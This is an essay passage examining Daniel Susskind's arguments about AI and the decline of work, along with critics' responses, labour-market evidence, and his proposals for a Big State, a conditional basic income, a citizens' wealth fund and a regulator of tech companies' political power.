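A defendant might prefer a human judge, but many people would say that a human ought to pass sentence whatever the defendant prefers. They say the same about firing weapons and making life-or-death decisions in medicine. Susskind reports several reasons for this view. Some philosophers follow Kant in thinking that only rational beings can exercise moral judgement, and that a machine could at best copy it. Others say that only a person can be held responsible. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, sees a kind of solidarity in one human being judging another.

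AGI also brings the broader task of alignment, which means making the machine's actions fit human values. Most writers on alignment assume that people should do this work, though Susskind notes that OpenAI's 2022 plan included training AI systems to do alignment research.

Susskind thinks the moral limit is secure only for people who give no weight at all to results, and he expects AGI to test even them. Anyone who counts results even a little must accept that a large enough improvement would outweigh the case for a human. For example, someone who wants a human judge because a person can explain a decision is appealing to a result, and a machine might come to explain its decisions better than a judge does.

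Moral rules may also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. A law requiring a judge to approve every criminal sentence would keep the judge in work, but not the clerks and lawyers who prepare the case, and one judge could approve many sentences that a machine had drafted.

### Advice to parents

Susskind turned this argument into advice in *What Should My Children Do?* (2026). He tells parents not to look for future-proof skills, because nobody knows enough about where AI is going. Hengesbaugh retells Susskind's cautionary example in *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals. In the 2010s, David Cameron's government wanted every British child to learn to code from the age of five, to give them the skills to succeed in the 21st century, but generative AI can now code quite well.

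Susskind wants schools to concentrate on the basics and teach AI alongside them. His precedent is the pocket calculator, which some people in the 1970s wanted to ban from classrooms and others wanted to embrace entirely. Schools ended up teaching pupils both to do sums themselves and to use calculators, which they allowed in some tests but not others. Penguin Random House's page for *What Should My Children Do?* summarizes this policy as "teach both, test both" and adds that children should train their attention as a skill.

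The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026) calls the book optimistic and says it relies heavily on a comparison with the calculator. That comparison seems too comfortable for Susskind, who wrote *A World Without Work*. A calculator made the pupil more useful because it did the arithmetic and left her to decide what to calculate. AGI, as he defines it, would make that decision too. Susskind also argues that the basics help people make sense of a strange new world, which does not depend on anybody finding a job.

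The last chapter, "Focus on who you are, not what you do", returns to the work that might survive AGI, from artists and athletes to carers, judges and politicians, and discusses whether there would be enough of these jobs to go around. Penguin Random House quotes favourable reviews, including one by Camilla Cavendish of the *Financial Times*, who found "a nuanced mixture of realism and optimism".

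Susskind also suggests that care work, teaching, nursing and the arts, which he says the economy undervalues today, could gain value under AGI because people want a human involved. This is plausible, since people would have more to spend on each other's company if machines made most other things cheap. But workers who had lost other jobs would compete for work in these few occupations, which would hold wages down. Several of these are also the "pink-collar" jobs that Susskind himself, in his account of unemployment, says some men refuse to take.

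### Richard Murnane's review

Richard Murnane is one of the three economists who proposed the 2003 hypothesis about routine tasks, which Susskind has argued against for about a decade. In *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, Murnane (2026) finds much to like in the book. He thinks it is sensible to tell parents not to steer children towards particular careers, and expects children who follow their interests to become happier adults. He calls the suggestion about care and teaching provocative. He also reports, without objecting, that Susskind counts critical thinking as a basic skill, alongside literacy and numeracy.

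Murnane is less sure about the forecast of a broad decline in employment, and calls the evidence so far mixed. He says AI has reduced demand for workers in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping, and raised it in engineering, data science, construction, and heating and cooling. His source for the increases is a September 2026 article in *The Economist*. Some of them may come from building data centres, and so reflect the construction of AI more than its use. He also cites an essay in *The Atlantic* by David Autor (his co-author in 2003) and James Manyika, who argue that the effect on jobs will depend on whether companies design AI to enhance workers' skills or to replace them. This is a fair point about choices still to be made, but it isn't an empirical finding.

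Murnane's main disagreement with Susskind is over soft skills, such as communicating well and working in a team. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to make them more important, and Susskind says he is mistaken. Murnane grants that digital companions have become impressive at mimicking empathy, but sides with Acemoglu. He says Ben Weidmann and David Deming have shown that soft skills continued to serve people well as AI developed. The paper he links to can't show that, because it dates from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and measures how much individuals contribute to teams of other people. It is good evidence that social skills matter among humans, but it doesn't test what happens when machines acquire some of them.

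The two men may be closer in their views than the review suggests. Susskind denies that skill at reading and handling people will protect workers, since machines can learn it too, but he thinks that being human may protect them where customers want a person. A hospice nurse has the skill and her patients want a person, so her job looks safe to both men. They would disagree about a manager whose staff only want clear instructions and a fair rota.

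### What has happened to jobs

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined how the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, they found no "discernible disruption", and most of the shifts they saw had begun by 2021. The researchers added "for now" to the title of their own summary, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Measuring the mix of occupations would miss harm confined to one group within an occupation.

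Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment across age groups in occupations exposed to AI. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the study follows the same firms for five years and sets employment in each age group at 100 in November 2022. In exposed occupations such as customer service, employment has fallen among young workers and held steady or grown among older ones. Because the sample is limited to the same firms, it leaves out start-ups, where some young workers may have found jobs.

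The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the decline began before the chatbot's release. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which gave firms another reason to stop hiring beginners. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

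Job losses have been small given how much machines can do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, begins with Geoffrey Hinton's advice ten years earlier to stop training radiologists. Hinton was largely right about the technology, and the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. But radiologists are in greater demand than before, partly because the population is ageing, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

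The article's explanation comes from Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose book *Messy Jobs* (2026) describes most jobs as bundles of tasks that somebody has to perform together. A radiologist also checks scans against a patient's history, decides what is urgent and signs the report. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk by Garicano, lists what can hold a bundle together: tasks that have to be synchronised, knowledge from one task that helps with the next, and results that can only be measured jointly. Such bundles are a difficulty for the Susskinds' task-by-task method. Garicano also expects the price of clean, easily checked tasks to collapse unless demand, regulation or a "humanness premium" protects them. The humanness premium is close to Susskind's preference limit.

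Some of the barriers to automating radiologists' work could be temporary. According to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept fully autonomous ones. Better models and new rules could remove both obstacles. The third reason it gives, that radiologists spend most of their time on things other than diagnosis, is more durable. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* objects that the profession is a poor guide to the rest of the labour market, which seems right for jobs with fewer legal barriers and tasks that are easier to separate. Hinton's timetable for radiology was wrong, but Daniel Susskind's claim is about the whole century. He would assign a decade in which machines took over part of a job while demand for the rest grew to the Age of Labour.

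### Workers' share of income

The other evidence from 2026 seems to favour Susskind. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. In Susskind's model, workers' share falls as machines take over tasks.

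But the fall began long before generative AI. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) reports that workers' share of income fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics series that goes back to 1947. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

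Part of the decline in workers' share of income may have little to do with employers. National accounts count as income the rent homeowners would receive if they let their homes, and ITIF's *The false panic over workers' declining share of income* reports that rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, against 68% for wages and salaries. ITIF attributes the gap to a housing shortage. In these figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, total pay grew while its share shrank, so we cannot judge from the share alone whether work is running out.

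Evidence about new tasks would be more directly relevant to Susskind's argument. If firms began giving most newly invented tasks to machines from the start, and displaced workers in many occupations could find work only at lower and lower pay, the superiority assumption would be hard to defend. Neither the share of income nor the number of radiologists measures either of these changes.

### Arvind Narayanan on laboratory milestones

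In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone, including AGI, will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's reasoning builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but compare it with earlier technologies such as electricity, where people still had to develop useful products after the initial discovery and others had to adopt them. Narayanan's team at Princeton studies what, besides capability, determines whether AI agents work in the real world. He complains that the public takes rising benchmark scores to mean that agents are about to take all our jobs. Radiology fits this account well, since AI got good scores years ago and hospitals are still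 hiring radiologists.

He makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves, which he takes seriously but doesn't worry about much. He also expects future jobs to be radically different. He advises people to build skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgement, because anyone who wrongly assumes that skills will soon be worthless will have wasted the best time in history to acquire them.

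Susskind largely agrees with Narayanan about the speed of change, since he too expects demand for human work to decline gradually. They disagree about what comes after the adjustment. Narayanan believes AI will mainly amplify what people can do, which requires that people still have something to add. This was true for some years in centaur chess, where a human and a computer play as a team, until the human's help no longer improved the computer's play.

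## Proposals for income, corporate power and life without jobs

If demand for human work withers as Daniel Susskind fears, the economy could still produce more than ever. He says an equal share of the world's output was worth a few hundred of today's dollars in the first century AD, and is worth $11,000 or $12,000 now. He regards technological unemployment as a symptom of this success, and would rather face its problems than the old one of producing enough to live on. In his April 2026 lecture, Susskind named four of them:

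- **Distribution.** For most people a job is the main or only source of income, so a country with too little work needs another way to share out what it produces.
- **Contribution.** Social solidarity rests partly on a feeling that everyone who can work does so and pays taxes. People without jobs would need some other way to contribute, and others would have to see them doing it.
- **Power.** A few large technology companies are likely to dominate people's lives even more than they do now.
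- **Meaning.** Some people get a sense of purpose from their work and would lose it along with their pay.

In his Oxford talk of January 2020, Susskind listed only inequality, power and meaning as problems. Contribution was already a reason for one of the book's main proposals, but he now treats it as a separate and neglected problem.

### Why education is not enough

Susskind still thinks more education is the best response for now, and he wants much more of it for adults. In his May lecture *Education*, Susskind (2026) says the United States spends about $18,000 a year on each public-school pupil, while the average adult gets about $10 a year through state-funded programmes.

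But training only helps people who lack skills, and does little for those who live far from the jobs or feel that the work is not for people like them. If there is not enough work for everyone (structural technological unemployment), training may only change who gets the remaining jobs. Training for work also doesn't prepare people to live without it, or limit what a large company can do.

### The Big State

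Susskind's answer to the distribution problem is a "Big State" that would tax more and share out the proceeds. He thinks the state will have to do this if the labour market no longer shares out income well enough, and he told his Oxford audience that he reached this conclusion from neither the left nor the right. Despite the name, he rejects central planning, because he thinks the twentieth century showed that planners cannot match free markets at producing things.

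Daniel Susskind would tax workers whose skills have kept their value, owners of capital, and large companies. As work declined, more of the revenue would have to come from capital and companies. If workers received 25% of national income, as in one example from his 2017 model, and the government wanted to spend 20% of national income on payments to citizens, a tax on pay alone would have to take 80% of workers' pay.

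A tax-funded payment doesn't change who owns capital. One member of the Oxford audience doubted that a basic income would do much about inequality, because wealth comes from owning shares. The book's proposed Citizens' Wealth Fund would address this by having the state hold stakes in valuable companies on behalf of its citizens. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Susskind compared the fund to mass education. Governments have spent a century spreading "human capital", the economists' term for skills, and he wants them to spread ownership of traditional capital too. His precedents are Norway's trillion-dollar fund and the Alaska Permanent Fund, then worth about $60 billion.

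*Review of World Without Work, Part 2* (2021), a hostile blog post, calls this expropriation. The word would fit if the state seized the shares, but it could also buy them on the market. Paying for them is the harder problem. Norway and Alaska had oil, but a country without such a windfall would have to tax or borrow first. *Soon a Robot Will Be Writing This Headline*, the *New York Times* review of the book, found Susskind's solutions thought-provoking but "not necessarily novel".

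The Big State would also support people who still had jobs. When employers need fewer workers, those workers have less bargaining power, and Susskind wants the state to make up for some of that loss. He borrows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term "countervailing power" for the forces, such as organised labour, that limit concentrated economic power. According to strategy+business, the measures could include laws to shorten hours and raise wages. Shorter hours might spread the remaining work among more people. Higher wages are riskier, because they give firms another reason to buy machines.

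A single country may also be unable to collect these taxes. Mike Jakeman, the strategy+business reviewer, thought Susskind's automated economy "seems insular and closed". He criticised the lack of discussion of immigration and of the shrinking working-age populations in much of North America, Europe and Asia. If a government raises taxes on capital, companies may report their profits elsewhere and rich residents may leave. The *New York Times* reviewer cites companies' existing use of tax loopholes as a reason for the state to do more, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the state can.

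The difficulty of taxing the gains depends on what kind of capital earns them. In Daniel Susskind's 2017 model, much of the income goes to owners of a fixed stock of traditional capital. If that stock is mostly land, a government can tax it without driving it abroad. Software and patents are much easier to move, at least on paper. To share in the income from those, a country would probably need tax agreements with other governments, or a wealth fund that owns foreign shares, as Norway's does.

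### Conditional basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work or want to. Daniel Susskind thinks it would help share out income but wouldn't get people to contribute to their community. He proposes a conditional basic income, which would go only to members of a community who meet its requirements. People who couldn't contribute through paid work and taxes would do something else that their community considers valuable.

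He supports the condition with the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others". *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) calls the principle behind this complaint reciprocity, meaning that people owe their society a productive contribution in return for what they receive from it. An unconditional payment would go to an unemployed surfer as well as to someone looking for a job.

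Elster's objection is weaker in the world Susskind is planning for. If machines did nearly all the work, the surfer would live mostly off their output, and it isn't obvious that the machines' owners deserve that income more than he does. Susskind can still reply that solidarity depends on how people feel. The remaining workers might resent paying taxes for people who seem to do nothing, even if most of the money came from capital. The case for conditions therefore depends partly on a prediction about public opinion. Alaska's fund, one of Susskind's own precedents, gives some reason to doubt that prediction, because it pays residents an annual dividend whether or not they work. But the dividend is too small to live on, so it is a weak test.

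Advocates of a universal payment object to conditions because someone has to judge who meets them. Widerquist, in *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal (Janus Debates Preview Part 3)*, complains that governments already make people prove they are needy and deserving before helping them. Stanford University's *Supporting UBI from the Perspective of Different Frameworks of Justice* collects related arguments, including that unconditional payments avoid stigma and make people less dependent on officials. These arguments apply with or without mass unemployment. Van Parijs and Vanderborght, two prominent supporters of universal basic income, say their case does not depend on the arrival of robots.

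Susskind would let each community decide what counts as a contribution. He suggests artistic and cultural work, political activity, education, housework and care. Jakeman credits him with admitting that he finds it hard to say exactly what should qualify. If housework counts, almost everyone qualifies, and the scheme becomes a universal basic income with added administration. But if officials require proof of worthwhile activity, they have to judge whether a painter is serious or how much care a grandmother needs. Political activity is even more awkward, because a majority could refuse to recognise campaigns it dislikes.

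Susskind replies that markets already fail to reward much valuable work. He told Fitch that about 15 million people in Britain regularly volunteer, half as many as have paid jobs, and that their work is worth an estimated £50 billion a year. That comes to about £3,300 per volunteer. A basic income that people could live on would need to be several times larger, so the average volunteer's work would be worth much less than the payment. The contribution would mainly show other people that the recipient was doing her part.

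### What a basic income would cost

The gross cost is the annual payment multiplied by the number of people who qualify. Suppose a country has 55 million adults and a national income of £3 trillion (round figures close to the UK's), and the payment is £12,000 a year. In this example, 5 million adults have not lived there long enough to count as members of the community, and 30 million of the other 50 million have jobs.

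| Who receives the payment | Recipients | Annual cost | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult | 55 million | £660 billion | 22% |
| Adults who meet the residence rule | 50 million | £600 billion | 20% |
| Those of them without paid work | 20 million | £240 billion | 8% |
| The same group, if only 10 million had jobs | 40 million | £480 billion | 16% |

Excluding people with jobs saves the most, but part of this saving is only apparent, because a government could pay everyone and recover the money from workers through higher taxes at a similar net cost. The saving also shrinks as jobs disappear, so the exclusion helps least in the world for which Daniel Susskind designed the scheme.

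The contribution requirement saves much less. If officials turned away one in ten of the 20 million people without work, they would save £24 billion, or 0.8% of national income, before paying anyone to check claims. The requirement is therefore justified only if it preserves solidarity. These estimates leave out any existing benefits that the payment would replace and any effect on people's willingness to take a job.

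Susskind told Fitch that it was too early for either kind of basic income, because he expected unemployment to be mainly frictional for the next couple of decades.

### The political power of technology companies

According to Strategy+business, Susskind expects a few large companies to dominate because advanced AI needs huge amounts of data and processing power, and because the biggest firms quickly buy promising start-ups. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft spent $131 billion on 435 acquisitions in the ten years to mid-2017.

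Competition law deals with economic power. Regulators can examine a company's prices, profits and market share, and break it up if necessary. Susskind thinks the greater worry in this century will be political power, by which he means a company's influence over liberty, democracy and social justice. A free social network may not overcharge anybody, but its managers still decide which political news millions of people see. Splitting it into two networks would give users a choice, but the managers of each would still make such decisions for their own users. Susskind, himself an economist, admitted that economists are not necessarily the best people to judge these matters.

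The book therefore proposes a new regulator to inspect companies for abuses of political power, much as competition authorities look for abuses of economic power. The same hostile blog post gives the regulator's name as the "Political Power Oversight Authority" and compares it to the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator.

A competition authority can use economists' methods to estimate whether a merger is likely to raise prices, but there is no agreed measure of how much a company's ranking of news harms democracy. In his May 2026 lecture, Susskind said that we still have almost no tools for identifying abuses of political power or deciding how to intervene. The regulator would also need independence from ministers, who might be tempted to punish a platform for carrying criticism of them. Governments sometimes want the same power themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic,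 Susskind noted that many countries had collected phone locations and card records to track the virus, and that public debate about privacy had gone quiet.

Political power affects distribution too. At the Oxford talk, someone suggested that companies might provide housing, transport and energy cheaply once automation had cut their costs. Susskind agreed with the argument he and his father had made, that technology could make expertise much more widely available, but said people would have to fight for this because it would not happen automatically. If a few companies control the machines, they could keep prices high even after their costs fall.

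### Does work give people meaning?

Susskind's most vivid evidence that people need work for more than money comes from the Austrian village of Marienthal. Its flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression, and by 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found growing apathy and ill will. People borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men without jobs walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street.

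Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, a paper for Brookings, adds that many later studies associate unemployment with a steep fall in life satisfaction, even after allowing for lost income. But he also reports less flattering evidence about work:

- In a survey of 17 rich countries, 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their life meaning.
- Almost 70% of American workers are either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged from it, and only half say they get a sense of identity from their job.
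- Almost 40% of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

These findings are compatible with those from Marienthal. A bored clerk may get little meaning from her tasks and still miss her colleagues and daily routine if she loses her job. Surveys of workers can't measure how much she would miss them.

Susskind also draws on history to suggest that attitudes to work could change. Ancient Thebes barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years, and Aristotle thought the life of an artisan ignoble. But Susskind probably shouldn't rely much on the ancient citizens, who could despise manual work because other people, many of them slaves, did it for them. Machines could do that work instead, but that alone would not give everyone the standing and political duties that citizens had.

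In the Brookings paper, Susskind concludes that the link between work and meaning is "highly contingent" on the person, the job, the place and the time. Work can be enough to give someone meaning, but it isn't necessary. He also doubts that studies of unemployment today can predict life in a society where most adults have no job. The people of Marienthal lost their work in a culture that expected them to have it, and someone whose neighbours didn't work either might feel less shame. The doubt is reasonable, although most families in Marienthal were out of work, and having so many neighbours in the same position evidently did not protect them. But they were also poor and had little time to adapt, so their experience can't show what would happen in a rich society over several generations.

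The paper applies this to the choice between a universal basic income and a job guarantee, under which the state offers work to people who can't find it elsewhere. Both provide an income, but a job guarantee makes more sense if people need work for meaning, and a basic income if they can find meaning outside work. Susskind notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu opposes redistribution as a substitute for jobs largely because he thinks it cannot give people a social purpose. Susskind does not choose between the policies in the paper, but says that their supporters should state and test what they assume about work. His own conditional basic income falls between the two, since it would ask people to do something useful without requiring the state to employ them.

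### Should the state shape leisure?

If paid work no longer fills most people's days, Susskind thinks governments will need leisure policies as well as labour-market policies. He points out that they already have some. Britain keeps its best museums free, encourages children to swim and ride a bike, and stops some works of art from being sold abroad. He also describes pensions as a leisure policy, one that supports free time only near the end of life. He complains to Fitch that governments otherwise treat leisure as an easy place to cut spending, and cites President Trump's attempts to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts. He wants politicians to go well beyond managing the economy and help citizens think about what makes a life worth living.

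Anthony Seldon, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman* in 2020, considered it immensely important but was disappointed by this part. He thought Susskind had asked the right question about what could replace the dignity of work, but had barely mentioned family, friendship, adult education, community, sport or volunteering as answers. He also objected that Susskind dismissed religion when many people were searching for meaning in it. These omissions matter because swimming lessons and free museums would do little to make up for the loss of a career.

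The last part of the Brookings paper takes up the principle, held by many liberal philosophers, that the state should be neutral between different ideas of the good life. A liberal might object on these grounds to the state deciding how people should spend their free time. Susskind distinguishes a strong version of the principle, under which policies must help every way of life equally, from a weak one, under which policies may have unequal effects as long as the government doesn't justify them by calling one way of life better. Existing policies already break the strong version. He argues that AI will force governments to break the weak one too, because when there is too little work, creating jobs favours work, and not creating them favours family, community or other pursuits.

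The argument is less conclusive for the weak version of neutrality. A government could defend a basic income by saying that cash lets people choose for themselves, without claiming that leisure is better than work. Susskind's best answer is that cash can't buy a job that doesn't exist, so people who want to work would have no real choice. But that shows the policy affects people unequally, which weak neutrality allows.

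How much the state interferes also depends on the policy. Free museums involve little interference because nobody has to visit them, but under a conditional basic income, a person with no wage or savings would have to do what her community approves of in order to eat. Susskind could reduce that pressure by having the Citizens' Wealth Fund pay every citizen an unconditional dividend and keeping the contribution requirement only for an additional payment.
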